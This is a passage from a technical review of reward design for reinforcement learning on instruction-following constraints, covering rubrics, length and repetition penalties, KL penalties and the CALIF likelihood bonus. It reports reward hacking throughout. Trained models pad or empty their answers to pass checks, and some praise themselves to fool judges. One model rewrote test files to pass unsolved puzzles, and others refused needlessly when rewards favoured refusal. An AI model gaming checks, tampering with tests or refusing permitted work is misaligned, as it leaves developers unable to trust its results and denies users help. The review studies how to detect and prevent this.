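The link between the rubrics and the fall in quality is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to errors and padding, and they ran each configuration only once. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. This smaller fall does not show that a more balanced rubric would protect quality, because the model had not trained on those rubrics.

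Presence criteria tend to make answers longer, because each extra fact can earn credit, whereas word-level constraints tend to make them shorter. A developer trying to prevent one-word answers may want some of that added length. A few criteria for content the request needs would withhold reward from a one-word answer such as "config", but a long list could replace empty answers with padded ones.

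### Which remedy fits which fault

Developers can distinguish the two faults with the comparisons that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

| Result of the comparison | Likely fault | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate judge, using the same rubric, withdraws the credit | The training judge errs | A stronger or fine-tuned judge, one criterion at a time, scripts for anything countable |
| A more accurate judge confirms the credit, but judges without the rubric prefer the earlier model | The rubric omits something | Criteria against the missing faults, a question about the request as a whole, updates to the rubric during training |

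A stronger judge cannot make up for criteria missing from a rubric, because it will only apply the same incomplete list more accurately. If a judge misses most violations, adding criteria will not fix that and may make its errors more frequent, since Zeng and colleagues found that judges do worse with more constraints per prompt.

Script-only training has the second fault, so better scripts for the same constraints would not help. IntentCheck addresses this fault by asking a judge a question about the request, but the judge can also make mistakes.

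The self-praise in He and colleagues' experiment involved both faults. The judge wrongly accepted claims of compliance as proof, which fine-tuning addressed. The rubric also did not penalize long self-evaluations, which would spoil an answer even if the judge ignored them, and the two new criteria filled that gap.

Those criteria came after the fault had appeared. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but its writers can't foresee every way an answer might go wrong. A general question, such as whether the answer serves the user, covers the faults they didn't foresee. But it is also vague, which is what developers use rubrics to avoid, and it leaves the judge to decide what quality means.

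## Penalties on length, repetition and detected faults

A penalty subtracts reward from every answer that has a particular fault, such as excess words or a repeated phrase. It targets only that fault, whereas a quality score has to cover everything that makes an answer good. Unlike the KL penalty, this kind of penalty does not apply to other behaviour. A few lines of code can often detect the fault, so penalties take little effort or compute. But the model may replace the fault with another that is not penalised.

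Most research on length and repetition penalties comes from training models to reason about mathematics, medicine or images. Of the studies discussed here, only two tested instruction following, and both are about length.

### Length penalties

The usual target is rambling. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), which tested only reasoning, gives the general form:

reward = original reward − ζ(L)

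where ζ(L) is the deduction for an answer of length L. The paper advises keeping the deduction small so that it does not disturb the rest of the reward. How small it has to be depends on the constraint.

Suppose the only constraint in the earlier flower-shop prompt is its minimum of 972 words, and the developer deducts a fixed amount for every word above 300. An answer of exactly 972 words would then be penalized for 672 words.

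| Deduction per word | 972-word answer, passes | Answer of up to 300 words, fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 − 0.672 = 0.328 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1 − 1.344 = −0.344 | 0 |

With a length penalty of 0.001 per word, the compliant answer scores higher than one that ignores the length constraint. This reverses at about 0.0015 for this prompt, so at 0.002 the model learns to ignore the constraint. The threshold depends on the required length. Even at 0.001, a model would get a higher reward by ignoring any minimum above 1,300 words.

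Additional constraints lower the turning point further. The real prompt had four constraints, so if the verifier reward is the mean of their results, meeting the length requirement adds only 0.25. A short answer that meets the other three scores 0.75, compared with 0.328 for the fully compliant answer. For the compliant answer to score higher, the deduction would have to stay below 0.0004 a word.

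The penalty also doesn't distinguish good answers from empty ones. The keyword loop from the flower-shop example gets the same deduction as 972 words of useful text. On prompts with an upper limit, where verifier-only training already shortens answers, the penalty encourages even shorter ones. Once every answer in a group passes, even a tiny deduction gets full weight, like the small quality bonus discussed earlier.

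A low cap on the length penalty keeps compliant answers from scoring below failing ones. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a penalty that starts only when an answer nears the maximum length allowed in training. The penalty then rises linearly to 0.1 and stays there, while a pass is worth 1.

A length penalty can lower accuracy even when it applies only near the end of the allowed length. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model levelled off at 55% accuracy on AIME 2024 without a penalty, and at 50% with a penalty on the last 4,000 tokens. The paper attributes the drop to the model settling on short answers before it had explored what worked.

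Length penalties are more useful when the reward favours long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained on general prompts without a penalty wrote longer and longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than those written without it. The comparison measured only length, so it does not show that the shorter answers were better.

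*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite problem, in which models trained on images and text wrote shorter and shorter answers, which often made them less correct. A length penalty applied only to incorrect answers stopped the decline. This penalty would not work with a verifier reward, because the one-word answer "config" counts as correct.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models exploited direct rewards for length, which were meant to encourage longer reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the number of reasoning steps instead, they capped the count at 20, partly so that the model would not learn merely to produce the keywords that mark a step.

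If the user has asked for a particular length, the reward can measure the distance from it. *LARFT* (2026), one of the two studies of instruction following, uses

length reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

where L is the number of words in the answer and c is the number requested. For a target of 972 words, an answer of 300 words earns 0.31 and an answer of 972 earns 1. The conflict in the table disappears, because the reward and the constraint agree about length. The formula suits "write 972 words" better than "write at least 972 words", since it would deduct 0.23 from a perfectly acceptable answer of 1,200.

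*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a similar reward, exp(−|L − c| / c), where L is the summary's length in tokens and c is the target length. This reward stopped summaries from running to as much as five times the target. A summary that long scores 0.02 on this term, but an almost empty one scores 0.37, so the term protects much less against short outputs.

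*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the other study with an instruction-following test, evaluates length control on IFBench, difficult chat prompts and creative writing. For IFBench, it reports the share of prompts that pass the strict check and the average number of tokens, and treats fewer tokens as better. A model whose answers shrank to the single word "config" could improve on both figures, so they don't measure whether length control preserves useful content.

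### Repetition penalties

A common repetition penalty counts short sequences of words or tokens. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains models to detect forged images and text, uses sequences of three:

penalty = −(1 − number of different sequences / total number of sequences)

The flower-shop loop has 970 three-word sequences, but only six distinct ones, so its penalty is −0.994, which is almost the maximum but may still be too small. With a reward of 1 for passing, the loop's total reward is 0.006, slightly more than that of a short, honest answer that fails. In a group with only these two kinds of answer, GRPO would reinforce the loop at full strength. The maximum penalty has to be larger than the reward for passing to rank the loop clearly below the failures.

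A larger penalty would remove the net reward for that loop, but it would not make the model solve the flower-shop problem. A meaningless text that uses only ten different words can run to 1,002 words without repeating any three-word sequence, so it would incur no penalty. A model is more likely to produce fluent filler, which also incurs little or no penalty.

Repetition is sometimes what the user wants. *ReasonXL* (2026) penalizes loops of up to five tokens, runs of four or more identical characters, and any token that makes up more than 15% of the text. This is a reasonable definition of degenerate text for its reasoning tasks, but it would penalize a correct answer to IFBench's constraint to put square brackets around every word, where the opening and closing brackets could each make up about a third of the tokens. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which describes a document transcription model,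 notes that a repetition penalty applied during generation, rather than training, can also discourage valid repeats, such as the same digit in several cells of a table.

The benefits are clearest when another part of the reward encourages loops. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with a reward that adapts the length of the model's reasoning. The table gives averages over six medical benchmarks.

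| Training | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 56.72% | 410 |
| Adaptive length, no repetition penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| Adaptive length, with repetition penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the model repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Qwen2.5 models trained the same way did not need the penalty, so the fault depends on the model as well as the reward.

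*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a milder version with the same Llama model. Under a reward that depended on length, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A repetition penalty improved its results on later tests and shortened its reasoning. The penalty worked best when the researchers applied it to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer, which may be because penalizing the whole answer also makes the good text before the repetition less likely.

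*DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Qwen3-8B got stuck in loops in 15.0% of runs when it received a penalty for each looping action, compared with 47.3% when it received a single loop reward for the whole episode.

None of these repetition studies tested instruction following. In the medical study, the model also had to answer the question correctly, so it could not keep its reward by replacing its loops with varied nonsense, whereas a model trained only on constraint checks could do so.

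### Penalties added during training

He et al. had to notice self-praise before they could add a criterion against it. Baldo et al. automated that step with a method called Dynalize, which they used to train their counselling and creative-writing models.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores, two for each of 16 prompts. A label marks each answer as above or below the average for its prompt.
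2. GLM 5.2 looks for a flaw that appears in the higher-scored answers but not in the lower-scored ones, and that makes an answer worse for the reader. Flaws in the lower-scored answers need no penalty because training already discourages them.
3. It describes the flaw in a way that a judge can check on a single answer. The flaw must appear under at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an active penalty already covers it. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
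4. A smaller and faster judge checks every training answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it any more.

The reward is then

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The next table compares this with training on the reward model alone.

| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, step 200 | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
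| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best scores and prevented most of the later decline. The improvement on MindEval was largest for faults typical of AI-written communication (1.14 points late in training), but clinical accuracy also rose, by 0.19. GLM 5.2 was used both to propose the penalties and to judge the benchmarks, which could favour the method. To check this on MindEval, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed an advantage at least as large. There were no human ratings.

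The method can penalize a fault only after it has become visible. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it was added. Once penalized, common faults became rarer but did not disappear. On new conversations, replies from the model trained with penalties still had almost two of the 20 listed faults on average, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties.

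The check for duplicates was also imperfect. Five of the 20 counselling penalties penalise overlong explanations of a technique or symptom. If several are active together, a reply can lose 0.5 several times for what is arguably one fault.

Most of the counselling penalties were for long or elaborate replies. Baldo and colleagues used the penalties to retrain the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs, in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. When they ran Dynalize with the retrained model, GLM 5.2 flagged replies that were now too short, such as "Night." and "Talk soon.", which had no warmth and did not refer to what the person had said. The retrained reward model may have learned to prefer short replies, or the penalties in the new run may have encouraged them, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

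### A penalty on file tampering

A much simpler penalty worked in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and a space for the expression, the other with the test. It returns both files, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

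The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 example solutions from another model, 1.2% of which happened to contain this kind of cheating. After reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward, the model cheated in 96.3% of its answers. They then repeated the training with a flat penalty p:

- 1 if the test passes and the answer solves the original puzzle
- 1 − p if the test passes but the answer does not solve the puzzle
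- 0 if the test fails

All three values of p tested (0.25, 0.50 and 0.75) brought cheating below 20%, and larger values worked better. The model also kept improving at the puzzles.

The GRPO formula suggests why the size of the penalty, p, mattered. Cheating earns a higher reward than an honest failure at all three values tested. If two of eight answers solve the puzzle, four cheat and two fail, the cheating answers get an advantage of +0.33 at p = 0.25, zero at 0.50 and −0.33 at 0.75. In a group with no honest solution, cheating has a positive advantage at all three values, so the penalty can discourage cheating only if the model can already solve some of the puzzles.

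The formula uses the correct result, which developers often don't have, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that comparing the returned files with the originals would be enough. A model can pass without solving the puzzle only by altering the test, the numbers or the target. The comparison detects all three changes, none of which is needed to solve the puzzle.

The unpenalized model also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, but there it wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into its code. Comparing files would miss this, so the researchers used a language model to detect it. Training with the puzzle penalty reduced this cheating from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

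Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better than the penalty. The model then hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method the researchers tried. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but with the stricter version the model solved no puzzles.

### Uneven rewards and over-refusal

A reward can discourage good answers without explicitly penalizing them if it scores an alternative higher. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse. The first reward depended on the type of prompt and on whether the answer contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

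| Prompt | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The first training set had 415 harmless prompts and 234 risky ones. A model that refused everything without looking at the image would average +0.12, while one that answered everything would average −0.12. The second set also had 260 ambiguous prompts. On that set, refusing everything would average +0.72 and answering everything would average about zero.

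These figures leave out a length penalty of 0.01 per word, which increases the advantage of refusing. An eight-word refusal loses 0.08 points, while a helpful 100-word answer loses 1 point.

Yao and colleagues used a larger model to classify the results. It labelled 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking when there were no ambiguous prompts, and 48.1% when there were. The category includes needless refusals, stock refusals and generic answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate was still 18.3% without ambiguous prompts.

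A second reward gave +0.5 for answering an ambiguous prompt and −0.2 for refusing it, and added credit for words shared with a reference answer. The small model's rates fell to 25.5% and 30.6%. Because both changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting the balance between the rewards for answering and refusing.

In a deliberately extreme test, one exact refusal sentence scored +5, most other answers scored −1, and answers longer than 15 words received a larger penalty. Models trained with GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%. The rates were 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others. The reward is unrealistic, but the test shows how far training can reduce varied answers to a template.

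Yao and colleagues also tried to penalize invented details. The reward fell for every content word that appeared neither in the reference answer nor in a prepared list of what the image showed, so an accurate word missing from both was penalized as much as an invented one. They introduced this penalty together with a bonus for naming listed objects, and the hacking rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four model sizes. They attribute the rise to superficial mentions of objects, which earned the bonus.

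When a vision model judged the details instead, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used questions about charts, so the judge may not be the only cause of the difference.

### When a penalty is safe

The puzzle penalty had an exact detector, targeted a fault that no legitimate solution shares, and left no easy substitute fault that the detector would miss. Each of the other penalties lacks at least one of these advantages.

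| Penalty | Exact detector | Fault absent from good answers | No easy substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tampering in the number puzzle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words above a fixed limit | Yes | No, some requests need length | No, the model can drop content |
| Repeated word sequences | Yes | Not when the user asks for repetition | No, the model can vary its filler |
| Faults named during training | No, a judge decides | Not always | No, but new penalties can follow |
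| Content words missing from two lists | No, the lists are incomplete | No | No, the model can repeat listed words |

A penalty can still help without all three. The repetition penalty rescued the medical model, and the evolving penalties improved counselling and fiction. In those cases the rest of the reward also measured something about the substance of the answer, either by checking for a correct solution or by using a reward model's score, so many substitutes would have lowered the model's reward. Whether a model can switch to a substitute without losing much reward therefore depends on the whole reward, not just the penalty.

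If the reward consists only of constraint checks, a model penalized for one unhelpful answer can easily switch to almost any other that meets the constraints. A developer could penalize exact copies of `<<title>>`, but the model could evade this as easily as the trap prompts. A penalty on answers shorter than ten words would catch "config", but it would also penalize a correct reply to a user who asked for one word, and the model could avoid it by adding ten words of filler.

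## Terms built from the starting model's own probabilities

A reward can use the probabilities of the reference policy, the frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, to detect answers that the original model was unlikely to give. The reference policy still answers as fully as the model did before the verifiers began to reward answers like "config". Many training set-ups already keep it in memory, so they don't need to add another model, as they usually would for a quality score. Nobody has to identify a specific fault either, as they would for a penalty. This method helps only where more probable answers also tend to be better.

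### Strengthening the KL penalty

The simplest option is to raise β, which sets the penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the verifier reward with seven values of β between 0 and 0.05. Higher values protected quality but reduced constraint satisfaction. A β of 0.05 brought quality back to its starting level but removed 96% of the gain in constraint satisfaction seen at their usual β of 0.001.

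Guo and colleagues found high hack rates even with a KL penalty, and they conclude that the penalty cannot effectively mitigate reward hacking. This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' result, but the only non-zero coefficient Guo and colleagues report is 0.005, a tenth of the value that restored quality for Yoon and colleagues. Both groups used GRPO in the same training library, so their coefficients are easier to compare with each other than with those used in PPO. The comparison is still rough, because Guo and colleagues trained a larger model with twice the learning rate and a much smaller batch, and they counted copied placeholders instead of rating answers.

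The two results are compatible. A weak penalty may leave the shortcuts in place, while one strong enough to remove them also stops the model from learning the constraints. Running the trap prompts on a model trained with a β of 0.05 would test this.

When Guo and colleagues added even the weak penalty to their full method, the IFEval score fell from 83.73 to 82.62 and the average over general benchmarks fell from 67.18 to 65.88. They call the effect minor. The drop on general benchmarks is surprising, since staying close to the starting model should protect its general abilities, but it may be noise.

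In theory, a KL penalty should do better than this. If the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward and training reaches its optimum, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled, as in the earlier example of three answers and a faulty proxy. On a prompt with one constraint, every passing answer earns 1, so the passing answers keep their original proportions. A model that gave ten full explanations for every "config" before training would still do so afterward. At a β of 0.05, the factor for passing answers is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so failing answers would almost disappear.

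The run at 0.05 did not come close to this optimum. This may be partly because IFBench's constraints differ from the training constraints, but the penalty probably also slowed training so much that four epochs changed little.

Even a perfectly trained model would give mostly empty answers wherever they already make up most of the answers that pass. In the earlier example of a hard limit, one-sentence answers were 5% of what the model wrote but 79% of what passed, so a perfectly trained model would give them 79% of the time.

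### Early stopping and other brakes

Developers can also limit drift by ending training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the gold-model study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton mentioned earlier, compared runs with different KL penalties. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which the paper calls "akin to early stopping". The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left it out of their other reinforcement learning runs. They tested learned reward models, not verifiers.

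In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training early. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. A different penalty coefficient might have changed the result.

Training on constraints also needs a detector, because the verifier reward does not show when answers stop being helpful. In the run by Goldstein and colleagues, answers had already become much shorter by the time the reward reached its maximum. Guo and colleagues describe an existing practice of stopping training when general capabilities start to degrade. That could also be too late, since a model may give empty answers to constrained prompts while still handling plain requests well.

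Rating constrained answers regularly during training would be a better guide. Yoon et al. and Pyatkin et al. compare ratings only from before and after training, so their results don't show how much constraint satisfaction a model can gain before quality starts to fall.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. They name the OLMo team as an example. Yoon and colleagues found that checkpoints from the OLMo 3 family had lower quality after RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the penalty when they trained base models, by setting β to zero.

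Ackermann and colleagues propose another brake, gradient regularisation, which maximises

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient of the average reward)²

The gradient measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that models often exploit a reward at a sharp peak, such as one odd format that misleads a judge, while answers similar to a good one are almost as good. In the paper's experiments with preference rewards and mathematics, the gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty.

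It may be less effective against near-empty answers. Under a ban on repeated words, any single-word answer passes, including "config", so the reward has no sharp peak there. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong.

### Rewarding likelihood directly

The KL penalty compares the two models on the full prompt, constraints included. Yoon and colleagues instead wanted to restore the request term that the verifier reward omits, so they scored each answer as a reply to the request alone. The score, ℓ, is the average log-probability per token under the reference policy, the same measure that fell so far under verifier-only training. In their first test, they added this score directly to the verifier reward r:

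reward = r + α × exp(ℓ) if r > 0, otherwise 0

They set α to 0.1, so the bonus could never exceed 0.1, since exp(ℓ) lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Its last column is the share of neighbouring token pairs that are distinct.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 | 0.713 |
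| Verifier reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 | not given |
| With direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 | 0.177 |

The bonus made answers more probable than before training, but their quality was even lower than with the verifier reward alone. Answers averaged 1,677 tokens with a limit of 2,048, so at least 63% of them were longer than 1,024 tokens.

Longer texts have a lower share of distinct pairs even when they are well written, so length explains part of the fall from 0.713 to 0.177. But multiplying each share by the average length gives roughly 300 distinct pairs per answer after training, compared with about 350 before, even though the answers became more than three times as long.

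The typical bonus rose only from about 0.02 to 0.05, but it could have such a large effect because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Once every answer in a group passes, even a tiny difference in bonus gets full weight.

The answers probably grew so long because the score is an average over tokens. For example, if the reference policy gives each word of a phrase a probability of 0.01 the first time and 0.99 whenever the phrase is repeated, each repetition raises the average probability.

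| Copies of the phrase | ℓ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.61 | 0.001 |
| 2 | −2.31 | 0.010 |
| 10 | −0.47 | 0.063 |
| 100 | −0.06 | 0.095 |

An ordinary answer with an ℓ of −1.50 gets a bonus of 0.022. The loop's bonus exceeds that at the fourth copy and rises slightly with each further copy.

### Why highly probable text repeats itself

Researchers knew about this problem before they trained models with verifiers. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared methods for choosing each word from a language model's probabilities. Methods that looked for the most probable text produced repetitive and generic text. In one example, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, got stuck in a loop. Sampling from the full range of words sometimes chose very improbable ones, and its text was the hardest to understand.

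Repetition also reinforces itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that after a sentence had appeared just once, the model became more likely to repeat it in over 90% of cases. The paper suggests that models learn to copy the next word from the earlier sentence as a shortcut. People usually avoid repeating whole sentences because doing so rarely adds information.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the repetition to the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and in the output, and greatly reduced the problem by making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on transcribing documents, describes the same self-reinforcing loops and argues that the method for choosing words is not their only cause.

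Sampling helps prevent loops because a random choice can break them. A likelihood bonus weakens this protection. If a sampled answer repeats itself, it earns a higher reward, and the update makes repetition more likely.

### CALIF's likelihood band

To avoid both very improbable and very predictable answers, Yoon and colleagues developed CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It gives a fixed bonus to answers whose likelihood falls within a band, which is set separately for each prompt:

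1. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the full prompt, with the constraints, and another to the request alone.
2. The same model scores both answers as replies to the request alone. The answer written under the constraints gives the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer gives the upper bound, ℓ₁.
3. During training, the reference policy scores each rollout in the same way, and the reward depends on where the score falls.

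| Likelihood score of the rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + α if r > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

An answer below ℓ₀ fits the request less naturally than the starting model's own attempt to meet the constraints, so it may have lost some of the content. An answer above ℓ₁ is more predictable than a normal reply without constraints, so it may be repetitive.

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, the bounds are −1.8 and −1.2, and α is 0.1. A one-word answer that meets the constraint and scores −5 gets a reward of 1. A full answer that meets it and scores −1.5 gets 1.1. A repetitive answer that meets it and scores −0.7 gets 0, the same as an answer that fails the constraint.

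A bonus of 0.1 barely separates the passing answers from one another when other answers in the group get no reward, as the earlier examples showed. The update then reinforces one-word answers almost as strongly as full ones. The bonus gets full weight only when every answer passes and none exceeds the ceiling, so much of the protection against empty answers may come from those groups.

The results for different bonus sizes fit this explanation, although Yoon and colleagues did not test it. CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and kept quality near its starting level at every bonus size (α) they tried, from 0.001 to 1.0. A bonus of 0.001 would hardly matter without normalisation.

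CALIF needs no judge or reward model. Before training, it generates two extra answers per prompt, which adds about 6% to the 32 rollouts each prompt gets over four epochs. During training, it runs one extra forward pass of the reference policy over each finished rollout, which takes much less compute than having a judge write an evaluation. For models with a thinking mode, CALIF scores only the final answer.

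### What CALIF gained and kept

Across the five model settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and average quality from 4.51 to 4.59. Verifier-only training had reached 44.93% constraint satisfaction, so CALIF kept about 43% of that gain without the loss of quality. Randomly mixing the starting models with the verifier-only models would give a quality of about 3.85 at the same constraint satisfaction as CALIF.

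CALIF's advantage over a stronger KL penalty is clearest for Qwen3-1.7B. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 6.56 points, while the stronger penalty (β = 0.05) raised it by only 0.78 at almost the same quality. CALIF also largely preserved quality without a KL penalty, so its results do not depend on combining it with one.

In the transition analysis, quality on prompts that went from fail to pass fell by an average of 0.28 points under CALIF and 2.05 under verifier-only training. On prompts that passed both times, quality rose by 0.01 points under CALIF and fell by 1.26 under verifier-only training. The fail-to-pass comparison probably overstates CALIF's advantage somewhat, because CALIF solved fewer new prompts and they may have been the easier ones. The pass-to-pass result is stronger evidence that CALIF prevented avoidable losses in quality.

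CALIF also beat verifier-only training in the judge's pairwise comparisons, with an adjusted win rate of 78.1%. The rate ranged from 71.8% for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking to 83.3% for Tülu 3. Some of these wins may come from prompts where CALIF broke the constraint.

On the three rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14. The table shows each score before and after CALIF training, using the same three metrics as the earlier table.

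| Model setting | ComplexBench utility | ComplexBench format | FollowBench answers that meet every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 50.9 | 53.8 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 → 55.0 | 51.5 → 52.9 | 58.7 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 59.4 | 55.6 → 54.2 | 64.7 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 → 63.2 | 57.7 → 58.8 | 67.7 → 70.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.9 → 58.6 | 51.4 → 55.1 | 65.3 → 67.9 |

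CALIF brought no improvement in five comparisons, three of them on utility. Utility changed by an average of −0.1 points across the five settings. CALIF preserved the usefulness of the answers but did not increase it, and most of its gains were in following instructions.

The sample answers suggest the same limit. The CALIF model wrote three informative sentences about the Python function that the verifier-only model had explained with the word "config", and scored 7, the same as the starting model. Its answer to the request about relativistic speed also scored 7, versus 5 for the starting model and 2 for the verifier-only model. But that answer incorrectly describes the velocity-addition formula as showing how time slows and mass increases. The formula describes how speeds combine. A likelihood score will not reliably catch such an error, because a fluent false statement can be as probable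 as a correct one.

### What each bound contributes

Yoon and colleagues removed one bound at a time on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, every passing answer up to the ceiling gets the same bonus, however improbable it is, so "config" earns the same reward as a full explanation. Quality fell to 2.16, the same as with the verifier reward alone, and answers became even shorter.

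Removing the upper bound did less damage. Answers grew longer and more predictable, but their quality was still 3.51, far above the 1.91 from the direct likelihood bonus. The difference is probably due to the fixed size of CALIF's bonus, since further repetition earns nothing extra once an answer clears the lower bound. Including the upper bound raised quality by another half a point.

Each bound normally depends on a single sampled answer, so chance could move it. To test the effect of this, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight answers of each kind and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average score. They used the inner ends of the intervals for a narrower band and the outer ends for a wider one. The narrower band gave 28.67% constraint satisfaction and a quality of 4.04, and the wider one gave 30.67% and 4.00. The position of the bounds seems to matter little for this model.

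### Likelihood compared with a judge's score

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with the judge bonus described earlier, which was the same size. The judge was the starting model itself in one version and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in the other.

| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | FollowBench answers that meet every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 67.9 |
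| Tülu 3 8B, own judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, own judge | 39.3% | 5.23 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 | 66.1 |

CALIF had the best result on 10 of 11 metrics for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with thinking. For Tülu 3, both judge bonuses lowered the FollowBench score below its starting level of 65.3.

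The judge bonuses gave higher response-quality scores in three of the four comparisons, as expected, because they are based on the evaluation prompt. The larger judge also led on both AdvancedIF metrics for Qwen3-4B, with 46.9% of answers meeting every criterion compared with 46.2% for CALIF, but that lead is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Both judge bonuses also gave slightly higher scores for word use on ComplexBench.

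The comparison does not show that likelihood measures quality better than a judge's rating, because the two methods also differ in other ways. CALIF sets its bounds separately for each prompt, whereas the judge bonus uses one threshold for all prompts. CALIF also gives no reward to suspiciously predictable answers, a safeguard the judge rule lacks. The comparison did not include a judge with a threshold for each prompt or an all-or-nothing check like IntentCheck, either of which might do better.

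### Where the likelihood band fails

CALIF does not remove the incentive for thin answers, because a thin answer that passes still earns the full verifier reward. If only one of eight answers passes and it is a single word, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as without CALIF. The lower bound helps only when the group also contains a fuller answer that passes, and such answers may be rare on hard constraints.

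The lower bound may also be too high for hard constraints. It comes from the starting model's attempt at the full prompt, and CALIF does not check whether that attempt met the constraints. If the model ignored a rule that every word must have a prime number of letters, its answer was ordinary prose with a relatively high likelihood. A good answer that obeys the rule will sound stranger, so its likelihood could fall below ℓ₀ and it would lose the bonus. This may be one reason CALIF lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

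The upper bound can also exclude good answers. Pyatkin and colleagues included copying tasks in IFTrain, where a correct answer repeats part of the prompt. After the first few words, the reference policy can easily predict the rest of the copy, so a correct answer may score above ℓ₁ and receive no reward.

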